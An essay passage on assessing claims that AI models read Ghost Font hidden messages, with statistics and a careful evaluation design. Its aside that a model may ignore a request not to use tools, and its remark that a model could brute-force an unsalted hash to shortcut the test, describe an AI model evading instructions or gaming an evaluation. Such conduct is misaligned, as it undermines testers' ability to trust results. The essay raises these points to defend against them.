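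Gosselin and Schyns averaged the pictures in which an observer had reported an S and subtracted the average of the rest. The result contained a blurry S, though it should have been more noise if the answers had nothing to do with the pictures. The observers had been picking out pictures in which the dots happened to fall a little more like an S than usual.

Averaging thousands of pictures cancels out features that didn't affect the answers, so even a slight preference for dark pixels along the curve of an S becomes visible.

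People and models may differ here, because the observers' false reports depended on the picture, whereas an answer about a missing image can depend only on the prompt and chance. Goodside's two answers could have depended on the image, or only on the prompt and chance. Asking one model about many noise images would help distinguish these possibilities. If the answers vary no more than those from repeated runs on a single image, the pixels probably contribute little. Asadi and colleagues propose a related check, comparing a model's answers with and without the image. The averaging method would also work on a model if someone asked it thousands of times whether a noise image contained an S.

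### Separating skill from willingness to answer

Gosselin and Schyns could count false reports but not correct ones, because no picture contained the letter. We need both to judge how well a reader detects messages. The hit rate is the share of images with a message in which the reader reports one. The false-alarm rate is the share of blank controls, which have no message, in which the reader reports one.

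A standard measure called d-prime combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It is 0 for 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. The idea is that each image gives the reader some evidence for a message, and the reader reports a message when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence from blank images forms one bell curve, and the evidence from images with messages forms another with the same spread. D-prime is the distance between their centres. A d-prime of 0 means the reader can't tell the two kinds of image apart.

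Suppose reader A reports a message in 90% of the images that have one and in 80% of the blanks. Reader B reports a message in 60% of the images that have one and in 5% of the blanks.

Reader A: d′ = 1.282 − 0.842 = 0.44

Reader B: d′ = 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.90

Someone who tested only images with messages would prefer reader A, which finds half as many again. But reader A's reports mean very little.

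| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 5% |
| d-prime | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| Chance that a reported message exists, if half of the images have one | 53% | 92% |
| The same chance, if one image in ten has one | 11% | 57% |

The last row matters for pictures that people find online and suspect of hiding something. If few of these pictures contain a hidden message, even a good reader's reports of messages will often be false.

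D-prime measures only how well a reader detects whether a message is present. A reader can detect that an image contains text and still get the words wrong, as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro seems to have done with the decoy. The accuracy of the words therefore needs its own score.

A lower false-alarm rate doesn't by itself show that a reader has improved. If reader A became more cautious and cut its false alarms to 5% with the same d-prime of 0.44, its hit rate would fall to about 11%. Similarly, a model that learns to decline more often could invent fewer messages in noise but miss most of the faint messages that are there.

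## What does one reported decoding of a still image show?

People who claim that a model read a hidden message rarely measure a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. They usually give one image to one model, once, and post the answer. Ghost Font prompted many such posts in July 2026. Three of them involve still images, and they seem to conflict with Mixfont's statement that no single frame of a video reveals anything about the message.

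| What the model received | Message in the video | Model's answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, GPT-5.6 Sol | GHOST FONT | WRITTEN IN GHOST FONT | 9 minutes 30 seconds |
| One screenshot, Claude Fable | GHOST FONT | GHOST | Not stated |
| A grid of 25 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol | FOFR SAYS YO | FOUR SAYS YO | About 40 minutes, with one nudge |

Hacker News commenters were already discussing the single frame and the screenshot on 11 July, the day Eric Lu announced the font. Neither comment includes the prompt. Incomplete records were common in that discussion. A user who had succeeded with a video declined to share the chat because the recording might contain metadata about them. They added that a shared chat leaves out the pictures the model made along the way. Those pictures are often the best evidence of how a model reached its answer.

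### The single frame

The user who tested the single frame thought Sol had succeeded where people fail, and wrote, "I can't read it from image (but AI can!)". But they also wondered where "WRITTEN IN" had come from, because the demonstration seemed to them to contain only "GHOST FONT".

Ghost Font's static decoy explains the answer very well, since the two match word for word. When the same user gave Sol a one-second clip, it answered "GHOST FONT", without the two extra words. A model guessing from the product's name would probably have given the same answer for both the frame and the clip.

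So Sol probably read real text that the user had missed on their own screen, and read it correctly. That is a respectable result for faint, coarse shading. Sol probably used tools to decode the text, since the user mentions data that Sol extracted from the image. But the result is not evidence about whether the moving message can be read from a single frame.

The picture may have combined more than one frame. If the user photographed the screen, an exposure of a fifteenth of a second would have captured two frames of a video running at 30 frames per second. Each dot would then appear twice, a few pixels apart vertically. If the letters and background move at the same speed in opposite directions, these doubled dots look the same inside and outside the letters, and only the edges of the letters differ. The decoy would become clearer, as it would in a longer exposure.

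This user's mistake was common. Replies on Hacker News pointed out that at least five model answers users had posted as successes, including this one, were the decoy. That count is a useful starting point for judging similar posts, especially if the typed message also contains the word "ghost".

One of the five shows that a person who already knows what a model reported is a poor judge of whether the image contains it. A user posted that Claude Opus 4.8 could read Ghost Font from a single prompt, and the answer was apparently "this is a ghost font". Someone objected that no demonstration video contained those words. Another user then cleared the text box, looked at the noise from a distance, and reported seeing "this is a ghost font". The decoy actually reads "written in ghost font", though several other people in the discussion remembered it as "written in ghost text". Perhaps the second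 user saw "ghost font" and took the rest from the model's answer, which they had just read.

### The screenshot

The source of Fable's answer, "GHOST", is harder to determine. The user attributed it to Python code that measured pixel density. When others complained that everyone was mistaking the decoy for the message, someone replied that "GHOST" was half of the default message, not the decoy.

But the word "GHOST" is in both, as well as in the product's name and at the top of its web page. This makes it a very uninformative test message, because even a model that saw no letters in the noise might have answered "GHOST".

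The mention of pixel density doesn't show whether Fable's program found the decoy or the real message either. A map of dot density would pick up the decoy, which people can see by blurring the picture. It would also pick up the moving letters of the real message if the generator gave them a slightly different density from the background. The program might then have found the real message in a single frame, which would be an interesting discovery about Ghost Font.

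The location of the word could separate these explanations. If the density map shows "GHOST" where the moving letters were, and the decoy's "GHOST" is somewhere else, the frame leaks the message. If the map shows it where the decoy is, the decoy fully explains the result. A second frame with a different typed message would be a better test, because only a leaked word would change with the message.

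If the screenshot showed the whole browser window, Fable could have read the message in plain letters from the text box without analysing any dots. The missing "FONT" counts against this, since a model reading a text box would be unlikely to stop halfway, but a screenshot cropped to exclude the text box would rule it out.

Changing the default message doesn't help much. One user posted page source with "HELLO HUMAN" in the text box instead of "GHOST FONT". That message avoids the overlap with the decoy but is still easy to guess.

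### The grid contains motion

The grid came from a user who posts as fofr. It had 25 frames in five rows of five, and GPT-5.6 Sol received it as one still image.

The message is in the differences between frames, so a grid preserves it but a single frame does not. A program can cut out any two of the grid's 25 tiles, align them, and subtract one from the other, as it would with two frames of a video.

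The grid is effectively a short video stored as a still image. Sol's answer is therefore compatible with Mixfont's claim about single frames, and it does not prove that a model can read a paused Ghost Font video. The grid is also a sensible way to show motion to a service that accepts only still images.

Whether a grid still contains the message depends on its size, so two people could both report testing "a 5 by 5 grid" when only one of their grids contained it. If the frames are 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the full-size grid measures 9,600 by 5,400 pixels and would take 50,700 of OpenAI's patches, well over the limit of 30,000 for one image. If the maker shrinks the grid to the size of a single frame, each tile is 384 by 216 pixels, and every new pixel averages 25 old ones. Dots two or three pixels wide blur into grey, and a movement of 4 pixels between frames becomes 0.8 of a pixel between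 tiles.

Sol is much more likely to have decoded the letters in the grid with code than to have seen them directly, though only a log of the code could confirm this. To read the letters directly, the model would have to match dots that lie hundreds of pixels apart, in separate tiles, and notice that the shift between matching dots differs inside and outside the letters. In the MVCAP-Bench tests, models that received 30 separate frames scored no better than guessing at a similar task. The 40-minute run also suggests that Sol operated on the image repeatedly.

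### Could Sol have got the words from somewhere else?

The decoy can't explain this answer, because "FOUR SAYS YO" shares no words with "written in Ghost Font". It isn't a default message either, so the grid is already far better evidence than the single frame or the screenshot.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the model guessed the message from the poster's name. People often type their own name or handle when they test a new toy, and a chat product may have the user's name from account settings or earlier conversations. A model with that information could guess a message like "Fofr says" followed by a greeting. However, a model that took the name from an account would presumably have spelled it correctly, so the wrong letter makes this explanation less likely.

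The effect of the nudge depends on its content. "Keep going" would give Sol more time and perhaps a second guess. If fofr had only rejected a first answer, the chance of a lucky guess would roughly double, which matters little when that chance is tiny. "Compare the tiles" would supply the method but none of the letters, so Sol would still have really recovered the text, but would not have worked out the method alone. A nudge that mentioned a greeting or a name would supply part of the answer.

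Sol could have used a web search to find out how Ghost Font works and what the decoy text is. It could not have found fofr's message that way unless someone had already published it, as Mixfont has done with the messages in its own samples.

File names can leak messages too. Mixfont offers an example video whose message is "only a human can read this", and the video's file name includes "only-a-human", the first three of the six words. A program that opens the file may well read the name. As a precaution, one Hacker News user renamed a video to "test.mp4" before uploading it, and the model returned the decoy.

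None of these routes fits the grid answer especially well, but they still matter because any one of them would have been enough for Sol to produce the words without decoding the dots.

### The wrong letter

Sol got nine of the ten letters right but gave "FOUR" instead of "FOFR". This error is more informative than a perfect answer would have been, because it suggests where the answer came from the language model instead of the picture.

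F and U don't look much alike. F has bars at the top and middle, while U has a second upright and a closed bottom. A reader who saw only a blurred F would more naturally report an E or a P. But "FOER" and "FOPR" aren't words, and "FOUR" is the only common English word that fits the other three letters.

Bayes' rule shows how a reader can have good evidence for the right letter and still choose the wrong one. Its odds form compares two explanations, A and B, in the light of evidence E:

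P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the odds before seeing it, and the second, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much better A predicts the evidence than B does.

Let A be "the word is FOUR" and B be "the word is FOFR". Suppose that, judging by ordinary English, FOUR is 10,000 times as likely. Suppose also that the recovered shape fits an F 100 times as well as a U. The odds are then

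10,000 × 1/100 = 100 to 1

in favour of FOUR. The picture pointed the right way, but not strongly enough to outweigh the rarity of the name. People do the same when they read a familiar word into a smudged label.

The rest of the answer supports this account. In English, "says yo" is unlikely to follow "four", so those letters probably came from the picture. A model inventing a whole message would more likely have produced a sentence that made sense. Sol seems to have read most of the letters from the picture and used its knowledge of words to settle a doubtful one. To confirm this, we would need the picture that Sol recovered just before it answered. If an independent reader sees a clear F there, the language model overrode it, but if the letter is a smudge, the program lost it earlier.

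Such an answer fails an exact match but gets two of the three words and 90% of the letters right. Anyone who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the answer can pick the one that suits their argument. Allowing one wrong letter in a ten-letter message raises the number of acceptable answers from 1 to 251, because each of the ten letters can change to any of 25 others. Allowing two raises it to 28,376. If the message is random letters, that is still a negligible share of the 141 trillion possible strings. The allowance matters more for ordinary phrases, because it is much easier to guess a phrase nearly right than exactly right.

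The 90% figure also overstates Sol's performance, because Sol got the name wrong, and the name was the part of the message that was hardest to guess from knowledge of ordinary language.

### Weighing a report

The same odds form works for whole reports. For the single frame, the two hypotheses are that Sol read the decoy and that Sol read the moving message. If a model reading the decoy would answer "WRITTEN IN GHOST FONT" nine times out of ten, and a model reading "GHOST FONT" would add "WRITTEN IN" only once in fifty, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 divided by 0.02, or 45 to 1 in favour of the decoy. The report would then be evidence against the user's claim that Sol read the moving message.

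Both explanations predict Fable's answer, "GHOST", about equally well, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change, even if the code looked impressive.

The grid requires more care, because blind guessing is not the only alternative to successful decoding. Suppose a model that can decode such a grid gets at least nine letters right half the time, and a blind guesser would do so once in a million attempts. The likelihood ratio is then 500,000 to 1 in favor of decoding over blind guessing.

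The words might also have reached the model by some other route, such as a hint or an earlier chat. If the chance of such a leak is 2%, and a leak would produce an equally good answer half the time, the chance of seeing this answer without any decoding rises from one in a million to about 0.02 × 0.5, or one in a hundred. The likelihood ratio then falls to 50 to 1. Making the message longer hardly changes this, because a leak can deliver a long message as easily as a short one.

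Whether evidence of 50 to 1 is enough depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. For a grid, even odds seem fair because programs have recovered Ghost Font messages from pairs of frames. The evidence would raise those odds to 50 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 98%. A single frame may contain no information about the moving message, so someone might start at 1 to 999. Equally good documentation would then raise the odds only to about 1 to 20, or roughly 5%.

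These probabilities are illustrative, and other people would choose different ones. But the calculation explains why it can be reasonable to accept fofr's report provisionally while doubting a single-frame report of the same quality. Ruling out leaks would help most, because it could restore most of the lost factor of 10,000, which no amount of extra detail about the model's reasoning would do.

### Many attempts, one post

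So far, each reported decoding has been treated as if it were the only attempt. Lu's announcement drew almost 18 million views in three days, according to Creative Bloq, and nobody knows how many viewers tested a model. People with a striking result are more likely to post it than people whose model returned static.

If a single attempt has a probability p of succeeding by luck, the chance of at least one lucky success in n independent attempts is

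1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1/1,000 and n = 200, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If one view in 10,000 led to a test, there would have been 1,800 attempts, and the chance would be 83%.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one lucky success, if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 83% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

This can drastically weaken a report. Suppose a capable model would always succeed, and luck would succeed one time in 1,000. A success on a single attempt announced in advance would then favour real ability over luck by 1,000 to 1. If we know only that at least one of 200 people succeeded, the ratio is about 5.5 to 1, because the chance of at least one lucky success is 0.18. This selection can occur even if the person who posted was honest and tried only once, because the other 199 people say nothing.

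Repeated attempts are most likely to produce a lucky success when the message is easy to guess. If a model has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing a default phrase, 20 attempts will produce at least one success 88% of the time. If an unusual message has a one in a million chance of being guessed, 1,800 attempts would produce a lucky success only about 0.2% of the time. Luck across many users is therefore not a good explanation of "FOUR SAYS YO" unless the model had help with the name.

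Selection can also mislead readers when the reported success is genuine. If a model can decode the image but does so in only 1% of runs, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. A post about that success would be true, with a convincing log and a correct answer, but readers would greatly overestimate how often the decoding works when they try it themselves.

A single report can cover several attempts. One Hacker News user mentioned that GPT-5.6 had needed a slightly longer video before it decoded the message, which makes the success a second attempt with a different input. A person who changes the prompt, the crop and the clip until the answer is right has used their knowledge of the answer to decide when to stop.

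"One attempt" can involve very different amounts of searching depending on the model's settings, though a correct recovery is still real. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an "ultra" mode in which the model uses subagents, additional agents that work on parts of a task. A single run in this mode could follow several lines of search.

### What one success or failure establishes

Suppose someone fixes the model, the image and the scoring in advance, runs one trial, and gets a success. The observed success rate is 100%, but the standard exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because a two-sided 95% interval excludes any true rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a success, and in a single trial that chance equals the true rate.

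Even this very wide interval overstates the evidence from a post that people see because the decoding succeeded. The interval assumes that the trial would have been counted even if it had failed. When people post only successes, every post shows one success in one trial, whether the model works 90% of the time or 1%.

Successful repeats quickly raise the lower limit on the success rate, to 48% after five successes in five planned runs and to 69% after ten in ten. But these figures apply only to the conditions the runs shared. Ten runs on the same grid measure how reliably the model decodes that grid, and the same leak or unusually clear frame could help it in every run.

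A well-documented single success proves that this system, with these settings and this much help, recovered this message once. This refutes a claim that AI can never do it, but doesn't establish how often the system succeeds. It can show that the model read the image directly only if the tools were off, and it provides little evidence about other encodings. A model that recovers moving dots by aligning frames may not be able to find a word in the broad shading of a street scene, because the two tasks require different operations.

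A single success could also reveal something about the image. If a model recovered a long random message from one Ghost Font frame, and every leak outside the picture had been ruled out, the frame must have carried information about the message. Mixfont's claim about single frames would then be false, and the next step would be to look for the flaw in the generator.

One failure leaves the success rate just as uncertain as one success does. The 95% interval after one failed trial runs from 0% to 97.5%, so a model that usually succeeds could easily fail once. The same caution applies to Lu's published failures with Fable and with Sol's ultra mode.

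Reported failures are selected too. Lu said in Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026) that Decoy Font emerged as an effective design from a series of attempts. This is a reasonable way to design a font, but it means that the published examples are the ones on which models did badly. If a model misreads only 5% of such images, a designer who tries 40 of them has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. A commenter in a discussion of Decoy Font made the same complaint, describing a designer who adjusts the image or switches models until a model misreads it, then writes a blog post.

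The image may also differ from the one the tester intended. In that discussion, a user whose browser extension forces dark backgrounds saw the decoy, and saw the real message only when the background was white. A screenshot from that browser would have differed from the image Mixfont published, so a model's failure to read the message in it would have applied only to the dark version.

A documented success is somewhat more informative than a documented failure because it refutes the claim that a model can't decode the image, which many people were making about Ghost Font. A failure refutes only the claim that the model always succeeds, which hardly anyone was making.

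## How should a claimed decoding be tested?

A good test measures how often a model decodes hidden messages and how often it reports ones that aren't there, and it prevents the model from getting the words any other way. Most of this is easy because the tester makes the images and knows what each one contains.

### Controls from three earlier disputes

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, that supposedly brightened faint sparks and phosphorescent screens. Hundreds of papers followed, according to the American Physical Society's history *September 1904*, and when other physicists saw nothing, believers blamed the sceptics' eyesight. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and watched an experiment in which an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the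 observers kept finding the bright and dim positions in the same places. He also describes asking them which way the prism faced, in a letter to *Nature* reprinted in Kook Science's *N ray*. They were wrong in all three trials, but people who were guessing would be wrong all three times in one case out of eight, so the result with the prism removed is much stronger evidence. A claimed decoding of an image can be tested the same way, by removing the property that supposedly holds the message and checking whether the answers change.

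The "Bible code" came from a 1994 paper by Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg. They took letters from the Hebrew text of Genesis at equal intervals, such as every 50th letter, and looked for the names of famous rabbis near their dates of birth or death. They put the odds of finding names and dates so close together by chance at 1 in 60,000, although the rabbis lived millennia after Genesis. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) pointed out that each rabbi had many possible names, nicknames and spellings, and that the original list used only a fraction of them. Using a small part of this freedom to choose names, they got an equally small figure from *War and Peace*. Leaving out 4 of the 32 rabbis also changed the original figure from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. A claimed decoding of an image needs a similar control, so a model that may try 20 filters on a suspicious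 image should also be free to try 20 on an image that nobody thinks holds a message.

The Vesuvius Challenge is a contest to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of 79 AD turned to charcoal. Software flattens the rolled papyrus in an X-ray scan, and machine learning marks where there seems to be ink. A model could invent letters, so the organisers combined several checks when they awarded the 2023 grand prize: reviewers reran the winning code, different models produced very similar pictures of the same area, and papyrologists read anonymised entries independently (Vesuvius Challenge, 2024). In June 2026, *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) provided a better check, a sharper scan of the same scroll. People can see ink deposits in its X-ray slices, and the deposits coincide with the text from 2023. The researchers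 also read all that survives of a second scroll, and nine papyrologists cross-checked the text. That reading depends more on the ink detector, which was trained partly on its own earlier output after an expert had filtered it, so training could have reinforced an early mistake.

### Random messages, fixed in advance

To test a claim that a model can read Ghost Font messages from a grid of frames, the tester first needs messages that nobody could guess. A program can draw three words at random from the 2,048-word English list that cryptocurrency wallets use for recovery phrases. Each word carries 11 bits, so three carry 33 bits, which makes about 8.6 billion possible messages. No two words on the list begin with the same four letters, so an unreadable ending rarely matters. The longest words have eight letters, so every message fits within Ghost Font's limit of 36 characters.

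A program has to draw the words of the message at random, because people asked for random words tend to pick vivid ones, and language models also pick some words more often than others. The tester also shouldn't replace a message because it looks too hard, since that would reintroduce human choice.

Before the first run, the tester publishes a hash of the messages. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives it. After the trial, the tester publishes the messages so that anyone can compute their hash. If it matches the one published earlier, the tester didn't change the messages after seeing the model's answers.

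The hash alone would reveal a short message, because anyone could hash every possible three-word message until one matched. At ten million hashes per second, a realistic speed for one processor core, that takes about 14 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol spent nearly that long on a one-second Ghost Font clip, so a model with a code tool and a copy of the hash could find the message without looking at the image.

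The solution is a salt, a long random string that the tester adds to the message before hashing:

published string = SHA-256(message + salt).

A salt of 128 random bits multiplies the number of texts to try by 2¹²⁸, which makes the search infeasible. The tester keeps the salt secret during the trial and publishes it with the message afterwards. If each image has its own hash, each needs its own salt, because otherwise all the blank images would have the same hash and anyone could pick them out. If a single hash covers a whole list of 30 random messages, the list is too hard to guess even without a salt, but adding one is easy.

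The same file should name the model, its settings, the prompt, the number of images and the scoring rule. This stops a tester from quietly changing the rules, but they could still publish ten hashes in different places and reveal only the one that worked. Announcing the trial in a dated public post makes this harder. The hash also can't show that the model never received the words, since a tester who knows them could put them in the prompt.

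It therefore helps if one person makes the images and another runs the model. Wood proposed this arrangement for N-rays in the letter that Kook Science reprints. One observer would swap two identical-looking screens, one containing wet paper, which should block the rays, and the other dry paper, which should let them through. A second observer would take a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place. Wood also wanted the same screen to stay sometimes for two or three exposures in a row, so that the photographer couldn't assume a change each time. With a vision model, a random order of messages and blanks serves the same purpose, and a script can replace the second observer.

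### Images with no message

Each blank control needs fresh noise. In a blank grid of frames, every dot moves with the background, so there is one direction of motion where a message image has two. A program could easily detect this difference without reading a letter. Some blanks should therefore contain scrambled letters, made by cutting the letter shapes into small squares and shuffling them. This removes the writing but keeps the amount of each kind of motion the same.

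A claimed decoding should be tested by running the same search on matched controls, because a long search finds something in almost any noise. Artificial Wasteland's *The Knock We Cannot Read* describes an attempt to decode 407 binary digits that a stranger had left on a website. The site's makers tried more than 120,000 decodings, then ran the same search on control strings made by shuffling the lengths of the original's runs of ones and zeros. Both the original and the controls produced scraps of English, but the original resembled English less closely than 91 of 100 controls did. Someone who had searched only the original could have mistaken its scraps for the start of a message.

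Ghost Font needs a further control because of its decoy. Leaving the text box empty produces a video with only the decoy, which the tester can turn into a grid. "Written in Ghost Font" is a correct answer to that grid, so the scorer shouldn't count it as a false decoding. But if the model gives the same answer when the grid also contains a typed message, it has found only the decoy. This control would have exposed several of the mistaken successes of July 2026. A grid with neither message nor decoy is also useful, but making one requires changing the generator.

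Next, the tester confirms that the messages can be recovered from the images. For the grid, a short program aligns two tiles and subtracts one from the other, and a person who doesn't know the words reads the result. If the person can't read it, the model's failure isn't evidence about what the model can perceive. Artificial Wasteland similarly counted a search's failure on the real string only if that search had first recovered a planted message. The tester should repeat the check on a copy resized to the limits of the model's service, because shrinking a grid can erase the dots. The tester has to make any change of settings before the first run and apply it to every image.

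A claim about a single frame needs a different test, because ordinary processing may find nothing in the frame and the dispute is about whether it contains anything. The tester can run the check on two frames from the same video to show that the generator works, then give the model only one.

### Running the model

The files should differ only in their pixels. The tester copies the pixel values into new files, without the metadata, and names the files with random numbers. File size can also reveal which images contain a message, because an image with a message may compress less well than a blank, so it is safer to save every image uncompressed at the same dimensions.

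The tester gives the model each image in a fresh session with no access to the other images, in case two of them share the same noise and because earlier answers could influence later ones. The tester also turns off web search and memory of past chats, and keeps the key off the machine where the model runs its code. If the model could download a ready-made decoder, the trial would no longer measure what it worked out by itself.

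The prompt should make "no message" an easy answer. It could say, "This image may or may not contain hidden text. If it does, give the exact words. If not, answer NONE." The wording should stay the same for every image, and no one should give the model hints during the trial. To learn whether a hint helps, a tester can run a second trial with the hint included from the start.

The model then processes the whole set twice, once with code and image tools off and once with them on. The runs without tools test whether it can read the hidden content directly. For these runs, the tools have to be disabled in the settings, because the model may ignore a request not to use them. The tester should also check the log to confirm that no tools ran.

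### Scoring and publishing

The main score should be the number of messages with all three words right and in order. Partial credit is a reasonable second score. A guesser who knew the word list would get at least two of the three words right about once in 1.4 million attempts, so getting two right is still very strong evidence. One correct word is much weaker evidence, because the same guesser would have about a 4% chance of getting at least one word right across 30 images.

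The scroll contest shows what it takes to keep to a rule. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) describes a prize for 10 readable characters within 4 square centimetres. The organisers reviewed 25 submissions, and several teams reached 7, 8 or 9 characters in the same patch of papyrus. For almost a month, the readers couldn't agree whether the next mark was a mu or a nu. Then a clearer image showed a stroke that made it an alpha and an iota, and the organisers awarded the prize. Ancient philosophers used the finished phrase, which supports the reading. But a familiar phrase can also tempt a reader, as "FOUR" apparently tempted Sol, so the visible stroke is the better evidence.

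Blind judges must also be free to reject a claimed decoding. Vesuvius Challenge's *Awarding the amazing autosegmentation work from 2024* reports that papyrologists reviewed two automated entries without knowing who had made them, and found that neither recovered as much text as the 2023 result.

When a model makes a cleaned-up picture and then reads it, its knowledge of language can fill in what the picture lacks. Angelotti and colleagues reduce this risk by training their ink detector on ink instead of letters and showing it squares of papyrus only about 0.6 millimetres wide, so it never sees a word it could complete. A tester can't restrict a chat model in this way, but can give the cleaned-up picture to a reader who hasn't seen the model's answer.

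That condition is easy to break. One student found the contest's first word, Greek for "purple", and a second contestant then found it by a different method. Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) calls the second discovery independent, but also mentions that the contestant chose the same area because he had seen the first result. He then drew labels by hand over what looked like letters and trained on them, and knowing the word could have helped him draw those labels.

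After the test, the tester publishes the images, messages, salts, prompts, answers and logs, including those from runs that crashed or ended in a refusal. The tester should count refusals separately, because a service that blocks anything resembling a CAPTCHA hasn't tried to read the image. Readers can then see the total number of attempts as well as the successes. For example, Dellinger's *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra recovered 44 of 50 known messages in an October 2026 study.

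### Did the carrier cause the answers?

Correct answers on random messages show that the information reached the model. The tester can then remove the supposed carrier, as Wood did, to find out whether the information came through it. For the grid, the tester can replace all 25 tiles with copies of the first. The dots, the decoy and the file format stay the same, but nothing moves from tile to tile. For a word in broad shading, a filter can flatten the shading and leave the fine detail.

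If the model still gets the messages right, either a single tile contains the message after all, for example through a difference in dot density, or the words are reaching the model from outside the picture. The test is to send a plain grey image with the same file name under the same conditions. If the model still gets the message right, the words must be coming from outside the picture.

A second check is to vary the carrier's strength. In the message images, all the dots inside the letters move in the letters' direction. The tester can make further sets in which only 75%, 50% or 25% of them do, while the rest move with the background. A model that reads the motion should do worse as the share falls, though not necessarily linearly. A leaked message would be just as available at 25% as at 100%. Running the ordinary recovery program on the same sets also helps. If the model still succeeds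 at shares well below the point where the program fails, it has either a better method or another source for the message, and the tester may be able to tell which from the log. SpookyBench's noise-only videos would suit both checks, since motion is meant to be their only carrier.

The third check scores the answers against a shuffled key, which randomly reassigns the messages among the images. With exact scoring and random words, this adds little, because a good score is already far above chance. A model with 24 correct answers out of 30 would match the shuffled key only 0.8 times on average. Shuffling is more useful when the scoring is generous. If a judge awards marks for similarity, a model that always answers with the same vague phrase may score well. It will score about as well against the shuffled key, which shows that its answers don't depend on the images.

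The shuffle has to be fair, and the one in the Bible code paper wasn't. McKay and colleagues found that the true pairing of rabbis and dates produced more word pairs to measure than about 98% of the shuffled pairings, so it didn't have the same chance of a good score as the others, whatever the text of Genesis contained. Message length could cause a similar problem with images. A model that can detect only the length of the text will still fit the right key better than a shuffled one, so the tester should swap messages only with others of about the same length.

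### Thirty messages and thirty blanks

Suppose the model reads 24 of 30 messages exactly and answers "NONE" to all 30 blanks. The observed success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%.

For the blanks, the observed rate is zero, so only an upper limit is of interest. It is the rate p at which 30 blanks in a row without a false decoding would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

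The model's true rate of false decodings could therefore be nearly 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of blanks gives a quick approximation of this limit. A two-sided interval, like the one for the successes, would put the limit at 11.6%.

| Images of each kind | 95% interval if 80% are correct | 95% upper limit if there are no false decodings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% to 97% | 26% |
| 30 | 61% to 92% | 10% |
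| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3% |
| 300 | 75% to 84% | 1% |

The number of images needed depends on the claim. A few are enough to show that a model can decode the carrier at all, because someone guessing from the word list would have only about a 1 in 286 million chance of getting even one of 30 messages exactly right. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time still has a 79% chance of decoding at least one of 30 images.

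The test needs far more blanks before anyone should trust the model on pictures found online. If one picture in ten has a message, and the model reads 80% of messages but falsely reports one in 9.5% of blanks, only about 48% of its reports will be right. With 300 blanks and no false decodings, the upper limit on the false-report rate drops to 1%, and at that rate 90% of its reports will be right.

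The intervals also assume 30 different images, not 30 runs on the same one.

Other results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Many correct with tools off, few false decodings | The model reads this carrier directly at these settings |
| Many correct with tools on, almost none with tools off | The model decodes the images with tools, and the logs should show the words becoming legible |
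| None correct in either condition, although the recovery program works | The model rarely or never succeeds at these settings, with a true rate probably below 10% |
| Many correct, but many false decodings too | The model can decode the images, but nobody should trust its reports without a key |
| No words correct, but far more reports of text for message images than for blanks | The model detects the text without reading it, which gives a positive d-prime |
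| The same phrase for message images and decoy-only images | The model finds only the decoy |
| Many correct after the tester removes the carrier | The words come from a leak or from another carrier |

The results in the fourth row are consistent with each other. A model could read nearly every real message and still invent one for every blank. It would decode well but be terrible at detecting whether a message is present. Random messages distinguish decoding from guessing, since guessing would not produce 24 exact answers.

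A small difference between the two tool settings can arise by chance. Suppose the model reads 24 images correctly with tools and 20 without. Both settings use the same images, so the test should compare the images it read correctly in only one setting. If it read six only with tools and two only without, the trial wouldn't show that tools helped, because eight flips of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 29% of the time.

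### Is this too much to ask?

A test of 120 runs is a lot to ask of someone who posts a surprising screenshot. If each tools-on run took 40 minutes, as the reported grid run did, 60 of them would take 40 hours in sequence. But they can run in parallel, and a script can make the images, send them and mark the exact answers. The amount of testing should also depend on the claim. "Sol read this grid once" needs good records but no trial. "AI can read Ghost Font" is a claim about a rate, and so is "AI can't", which designers often use to advertise their fonts. It is reasonable to expect people who make such claims, or sell products based on them, to measure the rate.

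The other objection is that random words are unfair. People read smudged writing partly by knowing what it is likely to say, and real hidden messages usually make sense, so a model that fails on "velvet canyon report" might well read "meet me at noon". A low score on random words therefore shouldn't be reported as a low score on ordinary sentences. But the tester can supply context without making the message easy to guess. One way is to put the list of 2,048 words in the prompt, which limits the possible words but leaves all 33 bits of uncertainty about which ones are hidden. Another is to use a fixed sentence with three random words in it, such as "the ___ is behind the ___ near the ___", and score only the blanks.

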